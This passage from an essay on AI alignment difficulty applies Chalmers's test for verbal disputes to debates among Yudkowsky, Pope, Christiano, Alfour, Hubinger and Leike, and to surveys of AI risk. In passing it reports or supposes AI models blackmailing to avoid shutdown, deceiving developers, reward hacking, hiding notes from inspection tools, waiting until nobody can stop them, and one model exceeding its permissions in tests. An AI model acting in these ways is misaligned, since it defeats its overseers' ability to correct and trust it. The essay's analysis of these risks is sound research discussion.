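Carlsmith's formula still works, because we can calculate the chance of failure on each profile using the chance of strong competition on that profile. But we can no longer calculate the total from one probability for difficulty and another for competition. In every row, the chance that a method exists stays at 80% and the chance that its tax is low stays at 50%. The overall chance of strong competition also stays the same, but the chance that developers will accept the tax changes by 12 points.

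If danger encourages restraint, evidence about alignment is also evidence about competition. Learning that the tax is low should raise a forecaster's estimate of the probability of strong competition from 70% to 90%, which makes the chance of failure in low-tax worlds 9.2% instead of 7.6%. The benefit of lowering the tax depends on why the tax and competition are related. A method that lowered the tax would cut the total risk from 32.85% to 21.9% if developers stayed as restrained as before, but only to 22.9% if they competed as hard as developers in other low-tax worlds. This risk compensation is small in the example because even strong competition rarely leads to failure once the tax is low.

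The same problem affects risks outside alignment. According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, the risk that people misuse aligned AI does not depend on how hard alignment is, assuming that someone will produce transformative AI. This assumption matters because if alignment is so hard that governments agree not to build such systems, the risk of misuse falls too.

### Fixing political will instead

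A scenario can also assume something about how people respond and leave the technical problem open. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) varies political will in this way. The invented example allows the same kind of comparison if we treat weak competition as the result of strong political will. If competition and difficulty are independent, the chance of failure is 17.5% when competition is weak and 45% when it is strong. Each figure is an average over low taxes, high taxes and no method, so it covers both easy and hard worlds.

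This kind of scenario can misstate the value of political will when competition is correlated with technical difficulty. If danger encourages restraint, political will tends to appear where the technical problem is worst. Only 17% of the weak-competition worlds then have a low tax, compared with 64% of the strong-competition worlds. The chance of failure is 28% when competition is weak and 35% when it is strong, so political will seems to reduce the chance of failure by only 7 points. Yet a treaty that weakened competition in the strong-competition worlds would cut their chance of failure from 35% to 13%, because most of them have the easier technical problem. If competition is instead stronger where alignment is harder, the comparison overstates the value of political will. The chance of failure is then 7% when competition is weak and 55% when it is strong, but the same treaty would cut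 the 55% only to 22%.

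## Do optimists and pessimists disagree about facts or about definitions?

A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* suggested that optimists often ask whether we could solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether we will. If that were the only difference, the two sides could agree about every fact, like the three forecasters in our worked example, and still argue about whether alignment is easy. This happens in published arguments, but most also contain a disagreement about facts.

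### Banning the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. He discusses an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being to the north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were.

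People often can't define their own words precisely, so it may be hard to tell whether they mean the same thing. Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and looking for a sentence, without that word, that the two sides still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. To check the second condition, they can imagine settling the sentence each way. If they would agree about the original question in both cases, the sentence is part of the dispute. The dispute is at least partly about facts if they find such a sentence, and verbal if they can't.

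Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that no others can express the issue, such as "good" in a language with no other moral terms. "Difficulty" isn't one of these, because we can ask whether a method exists, what developers give up by using it and who will use it without that word. We also have to ban close substitutes such as "hard", "easy" and "solvable", and sometimes "alignment" itself.

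Whether optimists and pessimists disagree about facts or definitions depends on who is arguing. One pair may disagree over a sentence only because they define its terms differently, while another pair disagrees over the same sentence because they believe different facts, so we have to test particular exchanges.

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. Chalmers points out that words sometimes matter anyway, for example when a court must decide what counts as murder. If a company promised not to build more powerful systems until alignment was "solved", the meaning of "solved" would matter even to people who agreed on all the facts.

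### Yudkowsky and Pope on training

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky thinks a method for building an aligned superintelligence exists. He believes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work, could probably build one in six months. So the delay tax might be small for developers who already knew the method, although his 2017 proposition puts it much higher for those who don't.

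Yudkowsky doesn't expect researchers to find the method in time, partly because they can't try again after a mistake that kills everyone. Competition also sets a deadline, since he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. He thinks either the deadline or the lack of retries would be extremely dangerous by itself.

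Competition also affects what Yudkowsky thinks developers have to align. He thinks a weak, safe system doesn't help if someone else builds a dangerous one six months later. He therefore wants the first developer to have an AI powerful enough to prevent that, and he thinks any AI this powerful is dangerous unless it is aligned. His claim that alignment is "lethally difficult" includes a forecast about other developers. Someone who says alignment is easy but means only that we can train a chatbot to behave well doesn't contradict him.

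Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who studies how AI systems might form values, disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky about more than definitions. Yudkowsky had argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) and put the chance of doom at around 5%.

One disagreement between Yudkowsky and Pope is about what human evolution shows about AI. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people use contraception and like ice cream, which didn't exist when their tastes evolved. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that training an AI towards one goal can produce a system that pursues another. Pope thinks the comparison shows roughly nothing about AI. He argues that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and reward circuits, while training changes an AI's values and thinking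 directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness that they could have learned to value, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values during training. On Pope's account, people come to like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward, so developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, which he says isn't necessarily easy.

The dispute between Pope and Yudkowsky is mostly factual. They would still disagree about a claim that uses neither "difficulty" nor "alignment": "The methods that make today's AI systems behave as intended will, with ordinary engineering, also work on systems that could kill everyone." Pope expects something close to this, because past advances in AI have usually worked well with existing alignment methods. Yudkowsky rejects it, arguing that developers can train a system safely only while its mistakes are survivable, so good behaviour has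 to carry over to conditions in which they never trained it. Yudkowsky would lose most of his technical case if he accepted the claim, and Pope could hardly keep his estimate at 5% if he rejected it.

Yudkowsky and Pope also disagree about how suddenly AI will improve. Yudkowsky thinks fast gains are likely and may break many safety methods at once. Pope expects smoother progress, though not necessarily slower. Smooth progress would give developers a better chance to correct early failures, because they would be more likely to meet each problem first in a system too weak to do much harm.

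One part of the exchange is more about definitions. On the podcast, Yudkowsky's example of a difficult task was getting an AI to copy a strawberry, down to its cells, without destroying the world. He said the difficulty wasn't in aligning an AI with our basic notions of morality. Pope objected that nobody could raise a person to care only about copying a strawberry, and that AI training works best for goals with many human examples. He would train an AI on broader goals, such as following instructions and doing science, and then have it work on the strawberry under human supervision.

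Optimists and pessimists are partly talking about different systems. Both could accept that it is easier to teach an AI ordinary morality than to give it one narrow goal and nothing else. The remaining disagreement is about whether an AI with good general values would keep acting on them while doing work that takes as much capability as copying a strawberry, which is again a question of whether current methods carry over.

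### Christiano and Alfour on the race

In December 2022, Christiano discussed the prospects for alignment with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour gave three main reasons for his pessimism: a race to the bottom between developers, technical problems of a kind people are bad at solving, and too little time because of the race. Christiano asked whether "race to the bottom" meant that developers would invest too little in alignment, that they would refuse to slow down, or something else. This is close to Chalmers's method, because Christiano was asking Alfour to state the claim without the phrase.

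| Question | Christiano | Alfour |
|---|---|---|
| How much of total investment will go to alignment? | 5–50%, depending on how severe the risk looks | 1–5% |
| How long will developers delay because of the risk? | 3–6 months if the danger is significant but subtle, and 1–2 years in his median bad case | He agreed |
| Can researchers test their methods before a catastrophe? | Probably, for the main problems he expects | He doubted that the results would carry over to real use |
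| Will early failures persuade companies to slow down? | Yes, at the leading companies | He doubted it |

Christiano and Alfour agreed about the length of the delay, where we might expect people who disagree about a race to differ most. Their figures for investment look far apart, but Christiano predicted that Alfour would say much of the spending wasn't real alignment work, and Alfour confirmed this. Suppose a company spends 20% of its budget on work it calls alignment, and Alfour thinks a tenth of that work is useful. Christiano could count 20% and Alfour 2%, and both forecasts would be correct. Their disagreement about investment is at least partly about what "alignment investment" means.

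Alfour said his larger concern was that funders can't easily tell which research helps. Christiano replied that he didn't see what this had to do with a race, since developers might spend 30% of their resources on alignment and still get little from it. In our terms, much of what Alfour first described as a race was a technical worry. He mostly doubted that researchers would find an alignment method in time, though he expected competition to make that harder.

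That worry remained after they clarified the terms. Christiano thought researchers could study reward hacking in the laboratory and clearly measure whether they were reducing it. If AI systems that deceive their developers turn out to be a problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study them the same way. Alfour expected systems to change once they had access to the outside world. For instance, a model that can keep notes on the internet may store information where tools for inspecting its internals can't find it.

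Christiano and Alfour also used "alignment" for different things. Another of Chalmers's techniques is to replace a word that people define differently with two numbered words. Here, alignment₁ could mean that a trained model tries to do what its operators want, and alignment₂ that the whole system does, including other models, notes and tools. Christiano broadly agreed that methods such as human feedback do little about the dangers Alfour saw in the larger system, so they were closer on this than they first appeared. But choosing a definition wouldn't settle whether people could foresee those dangers. Christiano thought that people who could judge an AI's plans well could also judge whether a plan would create a dangerous larger system. Alfour thought the consequences would become too hard to see.

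Their last disagreement was about how developers would react to failures. Alfour expected companies to dismiss bad behaviour seen in the laboratory, and he thought an AI would not misbehave in the real world until it expected to succeed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 are some evidence for Christiano's view, although most were short. We can also learn less from the incidents behind them about an AI that deliberately waits until nobody can stop it.

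### A year of lead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, expects a large delay tax and is pessimistic about competition. In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list he wrote in 2017, Nate Soares of MIRI imagines a team that could have an AI improving itself within a year if it ignored the risks. The team wants alarms that go off when the AI has dangerous thoughts, but finds that it can't read those thoughts without spending months rebuilding the system. Later the alarms may stop because the team has removed the symptoms of a problem and left its cause. Soares warned that the list was narrow and that the real trouble would probably start earlier, with developers who could see that an AI wanted to kill them but had no idea how to change it.

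He added that a full list of reasons why alignment is hard would include the temptations a team has to resist and the difficulty of finding a workable plan for using the AI, so he was counting some human behaviour as part of the difficulty. Someone who accepts all of this and objects only that temptation isn't part of *alignment* difficulty disagrees with him only about what the term means.

The claim that a careful group needs more than a year of lead is different, because we can state it without the banned words. It combines three predictions:

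- Making the AI safe will take the careful group more than a year longer than a reckless group would need.
- At least one rival won't do the same work.
- That rival could destroy the world if it finished first.

Optimists can reject different parts of Soares's argument. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead. One optimist thinks the safety work takes 14 months but expects every rival to wait. Another expects no rival to wait but thinks the work takes only three months. Both expect the leader to finish safely, but only the first would change her mind if she learned that a rival had refused to wait. Soares would have to argue with her about competition and with the second optimist about engineering. Both arguments would be about facts, though only the one about engineering would be technical.

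How long the work takes matters a great deal now. If Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, none of them has a long enough lead to absorb a delay of over a year.

### Hubinger, Leike and their critics

Some recent disagreements look larger in the titles than in the arguments. Hubinger called his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Two months later Leike, by then at Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved* (2026), whose subtitle says that it increasingly looks solvable.

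Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. People can still check what these models do, because the misaligned behaviour researchers have found is usually easy to recognise and models often reveal their bad intentions in their written reasoning. He remains worried because he expects more capable models to be better at hiding such intentions. He has become more optimistic about one danger, that learning to predict text might by itself produce a misaligned system, and has lowered his estimate of the chance that this causes a catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%.

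Leike reports more progress. Anthropic has one AI try to get a model to misbehave and another judge the result. By this measure, its models became considerably more aligned between May and November 2025. Simple additions to training almost eliminated harmful actions, such as blackmail, that models took to avoid being shut down. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could make these results too favourable, but Leike thinks this explains little of the improvement. He also says developers are still working "on easy mode" because they can understand what their models produce.

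Much of the contrast between Hubinger and Leike disappears if we describe their views without the words "hard" and "solvable". Both think current methods work fairly well on current models, that many of these methods will work less well when people can no longer check the output, and that AI systems should do much of the research needed after that. Both also worry about time. Hubinger mentions a race, and Leike thinks automated research could make AI improve much faster. Leike also says that solvable problems don't solve themselves, so when he calls alignment solvable, he isn't predicting that developers will solve it.

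Leike and Hubinger still differ in how much they expect from automated research. Leike thinks developers only need a trustworthy AI that is as good as people at alignment research. Since alignment researchers are experts in this work, they should be able to check what such an AI produces. Hubinger also supports the plan, but warns that aligning the AI researcher might already require solving some of the hardest problems. A commenter on Leike's essay argued that human scientists work separately and catch each other's mistakes, whereas closely related AI systems may all make the same subtle mistake. Researchers could test this by planting errors in alignment research and measuring how often such systems miss the same ones.

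The events of 2026 fit Hubinger's account and qualify Leike's. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its permissions in internal tests, so developers could still detect at least some misalignment. But this and the year's other incidents show that the improvements of 2025 had not made misbehaviour a minor problem across the industry.

Others agree on how current models behave but dispute how much we can learn from it. One reply to Hubinger argues that today's AI is evidence about the hard part of the problem, because it turned out more human-like and less ruthless than earlier pessimists predicted. Hubinger thinks the greatest danger will come from training on long-term tasks, which developers have done little of so far. If he is right, the human-like character of current models is weak evidence about later ones.

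Hubinger hopes to learn about later problems from "model organisms", which Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes as toy environments where researchers can study misalignment in real models and measure whether a remedy works. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepted that producing problems early could help, but only if researchers predict which problems will appear, manage to reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the dangerous system. He thought this would probably be hard. The two therefore disagree about how likely the experiments are to succeed, though they agree on what success would require.

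Chalmers notes that people can also seem to agree because they use a word differently. Yudkowsky, Hubinger and Leike would all accept that alignment is not solved. But Leike's immediate goal is a trustworthy AI that can do research at about human level, while Yudkowsky wants a system that can stop every other developer without killing everyone. If developers achieved Leike's goal, Yudkowsky could still say that nothing was solved. His 2025 book with Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and "anyone" includes a careful developer with no rivals. Removing competition from the definition of difficulty would therefore not end this disagreement.

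*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes an objection that is partly verbal and partly factual. It describes two ways developers could fail even in Hubinger's easy world, where misbehaviour is easy to detect. In the first, methods that worked on the previous model fail on a superintelligence clever enough to pass its safety tests. Misbehaviour would then not be easy to detect, so this is not the world Hubinger described. In the second, the leading developer knows what to do but rushes ahead because it fears a competitor or its chief executive wants power. That could happen in Hubinger's world, so the disagreement here is a factual one about how developers will behave.

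### What surveys can separate

If much of the dispute came from people counting different things, their answers should be closer when they are asked about those things separately. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people (about 38%) replied.

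| | Too little technical research | Systems not doing what their deployers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | About 30% | About 40% |
| Median | 20% | 30% |
| Lowest answer | 1.9% | 2% |
| Highest answer | 98% | 98% |

Of the 43 people whose published answers gave a single figure for each question, 29 gave a higher figure for the second question, nine gave the same figure for both, and five gave a lower one. One person who answered 26% and 66% gave three explanations, only the last of which is about whether a solution exists: developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, alignment might always reduce capability so that competition leads to disaster, or there might be no solution.

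However, the gap between the two answers is an imperfect measure of competition. For the first question, respondents had to compare our future with that of a world that made an enormous research effort, such as 10,000 researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before advanced AI arrived. One respondent gave similar answers, 25% and 30%, reasoning that a civilisation willing to make that effort would also be willing to give up some competitiveness. Another wasn't sure whether the first question included failures to apply the research.

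Even so, the answers suggest that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The median difference between a person's two answers was 5 percentage points, while the middle half of the answers to the first question ran from 10% to 50%. People still disagreed widely on each question when the two were asked separately. Some of that spread may still come from wording, since one respondent did not know whether "drastically" worse included a wonderful future that could have been even better. The sample was also small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

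Comparing different surveys is less informative. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) received replies from 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The question did not specify why the catastrophe happened, so if the same people had answered both surveys and understood them the same way, the estimates should have been at least as high as those in Bensinger's survey, but they were lower. The surveys drew on similar organisations, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from who replied.

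*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety research and measured how different arguments changed their views. A similar survey could directly test whether experts disagree about what "alignment" means. Researchers could give one group only a precise definition of the term and another group an argument about whether current methods will keep working. If the definition brought people's estimates closer together, they had been disagreeing partly about the word.
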